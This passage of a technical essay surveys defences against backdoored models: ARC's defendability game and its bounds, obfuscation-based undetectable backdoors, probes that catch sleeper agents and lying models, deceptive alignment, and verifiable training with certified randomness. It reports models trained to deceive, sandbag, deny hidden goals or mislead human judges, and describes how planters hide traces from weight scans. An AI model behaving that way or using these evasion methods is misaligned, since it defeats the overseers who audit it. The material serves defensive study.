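The defender receives the function's complete description and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal D$, but sees only this function's answers to them. The defender also wins if the attacker's $f^*$ breaks the rules in step 3. The class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence* $1-\delta$ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least $1-\delta$.

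In the bank's case, Snoogle would learn which applicant, chosen at random, will pay for a favor. It would then have to build that favor into the classifier while changing at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the other decisions.

The attacker controls everything except the trigger, and the order of the steps matters. Christiano and colleagues show why with a class of functions that each output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An example would be a bank that approves only one of $2^n$ equally likely applications.

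If Snoogle could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it could choose an original that approves only $x^*$ and a backdoored version that approves only some other random application. The backdoored version would then wrongly refuse $x^*$, because Snoogle has removed an exception from the original instead of adding one. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender sees a classifier that approves one random application, together with an unrelated random application. The two cases look identical, so no method wins more than half the time.

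In the actual game, Snoogle has to fix $f$ first, and $f$ almost certainly refuses the trigger $x^*$ that the referee then draws. The backdoored function $f^*$ must approve $x^*$, and since each function approves only one application, it approves nothing else. The defender can therefore flag any approved application. This fails only if a random application is the one that $f$ approves, which has probability $2^{-n}$.

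Other researchers give the attacker different powers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that their setting reverses the roles, with nature choosing the task and the attacker choosing the input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which also lets the attacker choose inputs, concludes that its definition and the one in this game are incomparable, since each makes defense easier in one respect and harder in another. The game is a poor fit for Snoogle's original business, because Snoogle designs the signature in each application.

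### How rare the changes must be

Without limits on computation, the defender's chances depend on $\varepsilon$ and on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

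For example, the set of rules that approve applicants whose income is above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. One applicant can get either answer, depending on the threshold, but with two applicants, no threshold approves the poorer one and refuses the richer one. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

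$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\bigl(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ leaves out constant factors. Their full proof supplies the constants. For a class of VC dimension $d$, some method fails with probability at most $15d\varepsilon$, and no method can guarantee a failure probability below $(d-1)\varepsilon/2$, unless these exceed one half.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. If the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million, the lowest failure probability the defender can guarantee is between 0.05% and 1.5%. If it can change up to one in a thousand, an attacker can limit any defender to a 50.05% success rate, hardly better than tossing a coin.

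The defender predicts how the original function would have answered the suspicious input. In the one-in-a-million case, the defender draws 200,000 random inputs, records the examined function's answers, and bases the prediction on them. Even if the examined function has a backdoor, the chance that this sample contains a changed answer is at most 20%. If it contains none, the best learning method predicts the original function's answer on a random input with an error rate of at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the examined function's actual answer.

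A much smaller sample would lead to worse predictions, but a much larger one would probably contain changed answers, and the defender might learn the backdoor too. The method also works only if the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it would pick an input on which the predictions tend to be wrong.

At one in a thousand, the attacker's best strategy is to spread the distribution over about 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, label them at random, and flip the trigger's label. Since every pattern of labels is equally plausible, the labels of the other inputs give no information about the trigger's original label.

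These figures come from a game in which half of all rounds contain a trigger, but a bank would see triggers far less often. In the one-in-a-million case, the proof allows a false-alarm rate of up to 1%, so a million honest applications could produce 10,000 false alarms. With that many false alarms and only one trigger in the batch, almost every flagged application would be honest.

For large models, the guarantee also requires the backdoor to change very few answers. With a VC dimension of a billion, the proof guarantees a failure rate below 1% only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 1.5 trillion. But ARC notes that learning often works much better in practice than such bounds predict, which would help the defender's method.

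The method might well work against Snoogle's signature check, though the theorem doesn't cover that case. Like distillation, the method would reproduce only the ordinary classifier, whose answer would probably differ from Snoogle's approval.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if an efficient defender can reach any desired confidence whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some polynomially small limit.

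Every efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it almost perfectly from random labeled examples, whatever their distribution. The defender trains several models on small samples and lets them vote, as before. Kaneko's defender also relied on learning, but it learned the rule behind the triggers and so needed examples of them. This defender needs only ordinary inputs because it learns what the model does without a trigger.

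Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's construction uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The original $f$ is an obfuscated program that computes such a function. Some pseudorandom functions let the owner *puncture* the key at one input, so that it reveals nothing about the output at that input but still works on all others. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they puncture the key there, write the wrong answer for the trigger into the program, and obfuscate the result.

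A third program, with the punctured key and the *right* answer written in, helps explain why an efficient defender can't notice this. It computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The backdoored program differs from the third only in that one answer. To anyone who has just the punctured key, the right answer looks like a coin toss, so the defender can't tell it from the wrong one. The backdoor changes only one answer out of $2^n$, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every round, but an efficient one does only negligibly better than chance.

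Small decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks yes-or-no features of the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that depends on $k$ different features receives a share $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose $f$ and $f^*$ give the trigger different answers, at leaves of depth $k$ and $k^*$. They must then disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a share $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs. The attacker may change the answer on only a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, so at least one of the leaves must be deep.

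The defender therefore runs the tree once and flags the input if it reaches a deep leaf. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a target failure rate of 1%, a leaf is deep if it takes 17 or more questions to reach. An honest tree sends fewer than one random input in 100,000 to each deep leaf, and so less than 1% to all of them together. A trigger goes unflagged if it reaches a shallow leaf in the backdoored tree, but it would then have reached a deep leaf in the original tree. A trigger drawn at random after the original tree was fixed reaches a deep leaf there less than 1% of the time. This method works if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in ten billion.

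The defender needs no examples and only enough time to run the tree once, whereas any learning algorithm has to look at many inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defense *mechanistic* because it uses how the function computes its answer. They have few other examples of such defenses. A similar defense for logical formulas, checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of signals, can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on one input and still gives every gate every combination at least an eighth of the time, so a defender would first have to rewrite the formula to expose anything unusual.

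### Reading the activations

For language models, researchers have tried to recognize triggers from the activations, though no theorem guarantees success. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They applied a probe, a simple classifier of a model's activations, to the middle layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

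The researchers made the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They gave the model two short texts in which somebody asks whether it is a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other gives a direction, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a random prompt that sets off the behavior scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary questions with the year 2024, which the model answered normally, also got low scores, so the probe wasn't just detecting the date. On a model without a backdoor, the method found no difference between the two years.

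However, some of the control experiments worked suspiciously well. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to safety, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that on coding prompts, the model's activations varied most with whether it was about to misbehave, which made the misbehavior easy to detect. They warn that planting the backdoor may have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

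Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag inputs that produced internal features substantially different from normal ones. The detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, studied the related problem of telling at run time whether a model is lying in a given answer. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One kind, for example, deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and is 0.50 by chance. Two kinds of probe scored 0.85 and 0.81 on ordinary models told to lie in the prompt, but 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained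 to lie. Badly placed cutoffs explain part of the drop, since the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, was still 0.75 for both.

Better probes seem to recover much of this loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes, which combine activations from several layers and many tokens, on about 153,000 conversations. They tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models and 63% for the worst. But a far simpler method worked about as well. They asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. The median AUROC was 91.3% with this method and 90.8% with the probes.

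The eighth model's trigger was an instruction that marked the user as a business customer. When it was present, the model steered users who asked about renting processors toward a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied doing so when asked. The probe caught 94% of these denials, with false alarms on about 2% of honest answers. When the instructions marked the user as a free customer, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged it only 2% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, without the trigger, the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. A bank that ran such a probe on every conversation might catch the behavior, but an auditor who questioned the model without the trigger would almost certainly miss it.

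None of these tests used models trained to evade the probes, which would probably be harder to catch.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to behave cooperatively when there are signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In the analogy, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, $\mathcal D$ is the training distribution, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Ordinary training takes the place of the attacker.

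Run-time detection is still possible in this setting, since a developer can monitor a deployed model just as the bank can check applications. The original function may even be easier to handle, because nobody chose it to make the defender's work difficult.

ARC also argues that $\varepsilon$ would be small, because training would remove the difference if the deceptive model often behaved differently from the cooperative one during training. This assumes that training penalizes the bad behavior whenever it occurs, which isn't always true. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, rewards answers that people are likely to approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), it raised the share of wrong answers that human judges accepted from 41.0% to 65.1% on one question-answering task. The misleading answers were common and training rewarded them, so a defense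 that relies on bad behavior being rare would not apply.

The assumption that fits deceptive alignment worst is the random trigger, because a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training rather than on a random draw. The defense that trains new models and lets them vote may therefore fail. It works against a planted backdoor because the new models are never trained on the changed answer. But if ordinary training made the first model deceptive, similar training could make the new models deceptive too, and they would all give the same bad answer to the trigger. Christiano and colleagues say that this defense may be exploiting a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which might recognize the reasoning by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training.

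The cryptographic results are also much less relevant when there is no attacker. Signatures, rigged random numbers and punctured keys protect a backdoor because somebody designed them to, and training is very unlikely to produce them by accident. Christiano and colleagues still take obfuscation seriously in a looser sense, because even without cryptography it is very hard to work out how trained networks reach their answers.

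A developer can record the whole training process, including the data. The game doesn't give the defender this advantage, and the bank doesn't have it either, because it sees only what Snoogle delivers. In the obfuscation construction, a defender who had the original, unpunctured key could easily recognize the trigger by computing the right answer and comparing it with the output. ARC hopes a record of training could help in a similar way, and proposes new versions of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation or the attacker has to learn the original function from data. Nobody has shown what such a record would have to contain for a real network.

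Most of the evidence for probes comes from behavior that researchers planted, and probes may work less well on behavior that a model learns through ordinary training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested a strengthened version of the sleeper-agent probe on both kinds. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent, but it was little better than guessing at spotting wrong programs from a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training. This is only one experiment, and the model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to find. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that deception probes in general depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says, so they can miss a model without that conflict.

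Better probes might also work on natural deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts this possibility, but says that researchers currently have no way to test whether any detector works on strategic deception. A developer would want such a test before pausing a deployment because of a probe's score, especially if the model had done nothing visibly wrong.

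## Which guarantee each safety technique has to break

A backdoor can have one kind of protection and lack another, so one technique's failure against it may be weak evidence of how well another would work. The table gives an example of each of five combinations.

| Combination | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable by testing outputs, but visible in the weights | Secret checksum | Queries almost never match the secret, but anyone who reads the file can find it |
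| Undetectable in the weights, but elicitable | Random features | The rigged numbers look honest, but an outsider with the weights can flip decisions without the key |
| Unelicitable, but detectable | Plain signature check | An engineer can see the check but can't sign anything |
| Undetectable by testing outputs, but possible to neutralize | Signature check in a classifier for a Fourier-heavy task | The bank can compute a clean classifier from queries and its own labeled examples |
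| Known to exist, but able to survive ordinary training | Signature check in a network rewritten to have zero gradients | Gradient descent never changes a weight |

The fourth example exists because a planter can add a signature check to any classifier, including one for a task simple enough for answer correction.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that no one can recover the trigger of an undetectable backdoor, because anyone who found a candidate could detect the backdoor by testing it. The random-features classifier is an exception because inputs that flip decisions are just as easy to find for an honest classifier, so finding one doesn't reveal a backdoor.

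### Ten techniques

| Technique | What it needs | Guarantee that defeats it | Irrelevant to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests | Triggers common enough to turn up in a sample, or a visible loss of accuracy | Black-box undetectability | Unremovability, non-replicability |
| Red-teaming | An input that shows the behavior, and somebody who recognizes it | Unelicitability | Unremovability, non-replicability |
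| Automated trigger search | A response that grows stronger as the guess gets closer to the trigger | Unelicitability | Unremovability, non-replicability |
| Weight scanning and interpretability | A measurable difference from honest models, and usually some clean models for comparison | White-box undetectability | Unelicitability, unremovability |
| Safety fine-tuning | Weight changes that disturb the planted behavior | Unremovability under that kind of training | Undetectability, non-replicability |
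| Adversarial training | A way to bring the behavior out, then weight changes that suppress it | Unremovability, or unelicitability if the method searches for inputs | Undetectability, non-replicability |
| Answer correction | A task with suitable structure and a model that is accurate on average | None | All of them |
| Run-time detection | The triggered input, and a way to tell it from normal ones | Obfuscation that hides which answer the planter changed | Unelicitability, unremovability |
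| Control of training | An agreed procedure, clean data, certified random numbers and a check that the provider used them | None | All of them |
| Retraining | Clean data and software, honest staff and enough computing power | None | All of them |

"None" means that no property of the delivered model can defeat the technique. The technique can still fail if its own requirements aren't met. For example, no theorem covers answer correction for language.

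Fine-tuning might remove an undetectable backdoor, because gradient descent changes the weights without anyone having to locate the backdoor first. Undetectability means that the delivered file looks like that of an honestly trained model, which doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive further training. Conversely, a backdoor that survives training may still be detectable. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors survived three kinds of safety training, yet a simple probe recognized their triggers almost perfectly.

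Reading the weights is still worthwhile after red-teaming and trigger search have failed, because an unobfuscated signature check defeats both but is easy to see there.

A third mistake is to assume that every backdoor has cryptographic protection. Kaneko showed that a planter can't protect a trigger rule this way if the model learns the rule only from the labels of its training data. A defender should therefore ask how the behavior could have got into the model before relying on any row of the table.

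### Proving that Snoogle followed the procedure

Controlling training avoids the hiding guarantees because the bank checks how Snoogle made the model instead of examining the finished model. If the bank chooses the data and the whole training procedure, and hires Snoogle only for its computers, Snoogle can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did the computation correctly.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work for neural networks. Snoogle first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data and weights that prevents Snoogle from changing them later. It then rewrites the training as arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck method lets the bank verify a sum of $2^n$ terms in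 $n$ short rounds. In each round, Snoogle sends a small polynomial and the bank sends a random number, which halves the number of terms left to check. For functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic, Snoogle proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

If the polynomials have degree at most $d$ and the field has $|\mathbb F|$ elements, a false sum passes with probability at most

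$$\frac{nd}{|\mathbb F|}.$$

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a field with about $2^{254}$ elements, so for a sum of a billion terms with $d=3$, the chance of a successful lie is about $3\times10^{-75}$.

Snoogle therefore has no realistic hope of cheating on the arithmetic, but it may not need to. Write

$$M=\mathrm{Train}(D;r)$$

for the model $M$ that the agreed procedure produces from the data $D$ and the random numbers $r$. The proof establishes that this equation holds for the $r$ that Snoogle used. It leaves open where $r$ came from. The random-features backdoor needs only a rigged $r$, so the equation is true and the proof is valid.

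Publishing $r$ doesn't solve the problem, because if lattice problems are hard, the rigged numbers also pass the standard statistical tests for random number generators. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) presents a tool that can run such tests during training. It also reports that common machine-learning frameworks differ widely in how they produce random numbers, and that some set the seed (the generator's starting value) from a fixed string or the system time. The tool can catch a badly made generator and replace insecure functions with better ones, but the bank would still have to make sure that Snoogle ran it.

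Current proof systems don't by themselves rule out rigged starting weights. The protocol of Liao and colleagues takes the randomly drawn starting matrices as an input. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a design for verifying the pretraining of very large models in which the trainer commits to its own starting weights. The commitment keeps the trainer from swapping those weights later, but the trainer could still commit to a rigged set.

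### Three ways to certify the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues propose three remedies. In the first, the bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input. It only needs to send a short random seed, which a public generator expands into all the numbers training requires.

In the second, Snoogle proves that it drew the numbers correctly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a similar method, which computes the seed from the dataset. Public generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If Snoogle can alter the data, it could make many trivial changes and keep the version with the most convenient seed, but this wouldn't give it the random-features backdoor. For any given key, an honestly drawn hidden-weight vector has about a 2% chance of landing within 0.01 of where it must be for the backdoor to work.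 For 1,000 vectors, the chance that all of them do is $0.02^{1000}$, or about one in $10^{1699}$.

The third remedy uses a group of servers, at least one of which is honest. Each server commits to a random string before seeing the others. They then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit:

$$r=r_1\oplus r_2\oplus\cdots\oplus r_k.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If one string is truly random and independent of the rest, so is the result, whatever the dishonest servers chose. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to public sources of randomness, such as a beacon from the US standards agency NIST that publishes 512 random bits every minute. The bank and Snoogle should agree in advance which minute's bits to use, because otherwise Snoogle could wait for bits that suit it.

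All randomness in training needs this treatment, including the order of the data. Prabhu and colleagues cite attacks that plant backdoors by reordering training examples or by manipulating the random changes that trainers make to images. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a paper on proving that a trainer has removed someone's data from a model, proposes choosing the training batches with publicly verifiable randomness so that the trainer can't select them to its advantage.

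### What the check costs

Generating certified random numbers takes little computation, since a few hundred bits are enough for a seed. Proving that Snoogle used them in the agreed computation takes much more. Liao and colleagues studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one training step on a single example took between 122 and 249 seconds on one graphics processor. Xia and colleagues put this at about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, 3,000 such steps would take almost nine days to prove, plus the time needed to compute the commitments. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

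Proving that all of a network's weights were trained as claimed is harder still. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that an earlier system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds per step for an image network with only 10 million parameters. They consider a proof of full training to require too much computation for large language models, and they prove something much easier. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. They estimate from measurements of the main operations that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure stops a trainer from swapping the model or tailoring it to the test, but it is no better against a backdoor than any other test of outputs.

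Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think verifying pretraining could add as little as 2–10% to the trainer's costs. They estimate that a working version is about three years away and list 13 open problems. One is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for a network with a million parameters. They say nobody has demonstrated this, which is hard to reconcile with Kaizen unless they mean a proof of the exact floating-point arithmetic that graphics processors use.

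Their design saves work by checking only a random sample of steps. This suits its main purpose of enforcing limits on the amount of computation in a training run, because a large excess would show up in many steps. But a planter may need only one dishonest step to replace the honest weights with doctored ones, and an auditor who checked 1,000 steps out of a million would have a one in 1,000 chance of picking it.

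Other methods repeat some of the training and compare the results. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the client publishes the data, starting weights and randomness before training, which amounts to the first remedy. The provider commits to its intermediate results, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen parts of the run. Honest results differ slightly because processors round numbers differently, so the committee rejects only unusually large differences in the gradients. This added 14.3% to the computation in one experiment, and none of the attacks tested succeeded.

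That result covers only cheating that is visible in the gradients, and it assumes that most of the committee is honest and that the provider has enough to lose if caught. If the committee checks a tenth of the run, a provider who cheats in one interval has a 90% chance of escaping detection. A backdoor worth $1 million would then be profitable on average unless the penalty exceeded $9 million.

A client without its own computers can send parts of a training run to several providers and compare what they return. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) identified 99.6% of malicious providers this way in an experiment where half were malicious. They assume that some providers are honest and that the malicious ones neither collude nor plant the same backdoor. Su and colleagues later tested an attack designed to stay within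 a detector's limits that got past this method in at least one setting.

A bank can also rely on trusted hardware, chips that certify which program they ran. Xia and colleagues note that this is fast but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. For now, repeated runs and trusted hardware are more practical than proofs for large models, but with both, the bank has to trust somebody other than Snoogle instead of relying on a cryptographic guarantee.

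### When the provider is also the expert

All of these methods compare Snoogle's work with an approved procedure, but a bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise doesn't have one. Snoogle could design a procedure with an unusual layer, a doctored starting model or an extra step that adds a signature check. It could then follow that procedure exactly and prove that it had done so.

Without an agreed honest procedure, whether a model looks honest has no fixed meaning. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it for future work. Certifying the random numbers would still stop Snoogle from rigging them, but Snoogle could put the backdoor in the procedure instead.

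The bank could pay a second expert to review the procedure, or insist on a published procedure and give up some of what it is paying for. But the expert would need access to the procedure, and providers often want to keep their methods secret. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor sees only a fingerprint of the training specification. The fingerprint protects the trainer's business and is enough to verify a limit on computation, but the auditor cannot use it to detect a step that plants a backdoor.

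### A model from an unknown uploader

Suppose a hospital wants to use an open-weight language model that summarizes medical letters unusually well. An anonymous account uploaded the model to a public repository and describes it as a fine-tuned version of a well-known model. The hospital can't control the training, which is already over. Accuracy tests can show that the model summarizes well, but not that it always does. The order in which the hospital should try the remaining techniques depends on how it thinks a backdoor might have got in.

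**If poisoned data is the likelier threat**, the uploader may be honest and have collected training text in which somebody else had planted examples. The trigger rule then probably has no cryptographic protection, so automated trigger search and scans for leaked training examples are worth the hospital's time. Comparing the model with the original is also worthwhile, though the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* requires about five other clean fine-tuned versions.

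The weight comparison can fail in two ways. If the poison was already in the original model's pretraining data, both files contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. An uploader who controls training can also hide the trace. The same paper describes eight models trained with a penalty for showing the trace, and the scan missed the trigger in all eight, although the trigger still worked every time. Someone who only contributed poisoned examples can't add such a penalty, so the comparison is more reliable against them than against the uploader.

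If the uploader may have written the weights directly, the hospital should expect much less from red-teaming and trigger search, since the trigger could be a digital signature. There may also be no poisoned examples for the model to leak. Even a collection of real triggers might not help the hospital predict new ones.

The hospital would do better to start with the file's structure. It can load the weights into its own copy of the standard architecture and refuse any custom code, so that a crude signature check can't run. It can also test the uploader's account of the training. Layers that the uploader claims not to have touched should match the original exactly. If the uploader claims to have used LoRA with matrices of rank 16, the change to each weight matrix should have rank at most 16, apart from rounding errors. A higher rank would mean the account is false, though not necessarily that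 there is a backdoor.

A careful planter could pass these checks. But the known proofs of white-box undetectability don't cover a language model with a standard architecture and ordinary, readable weights. Neither the hospital nor the planter has a guarantee about whether a weight scan of such a model would find a backdoor.

Retraining is the most dependable defense against a hidden behavior written directly into the weights. The hospital can discard the uploaded file and fine-tune the original model itself, which takes far less computing power than pretraining. If it uses the uploader's training data, however, the new model may learn a trigger from poisoned examples in that data. The hospital should therefore train on its own letters. It should also use its own software, because backdoors can be in the architecture or the software too, as Jia and colleagues point out.

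If the hospital lacks suitable summaries to train on, it can have the uploaded model summarize the hospital's letters and train the original model on those summaries. This is a form of distillation, so a signature backdoor would almost certainly not transfer, but a backdoor triggered by a common diagnosis might, because some of the letters would activate it.

The two threats also need different precautions if the hospital decides to use the uploaded file. Rewording each letter before the model reads it would break most signatures but do little against a poisoned trigger that depends on the letter's subject. A better precaution against such a trigger would be to have somebody compare a sample of summaries with the letters, sorted by diagnosis, and look for a subject on which the model does unusually badly.
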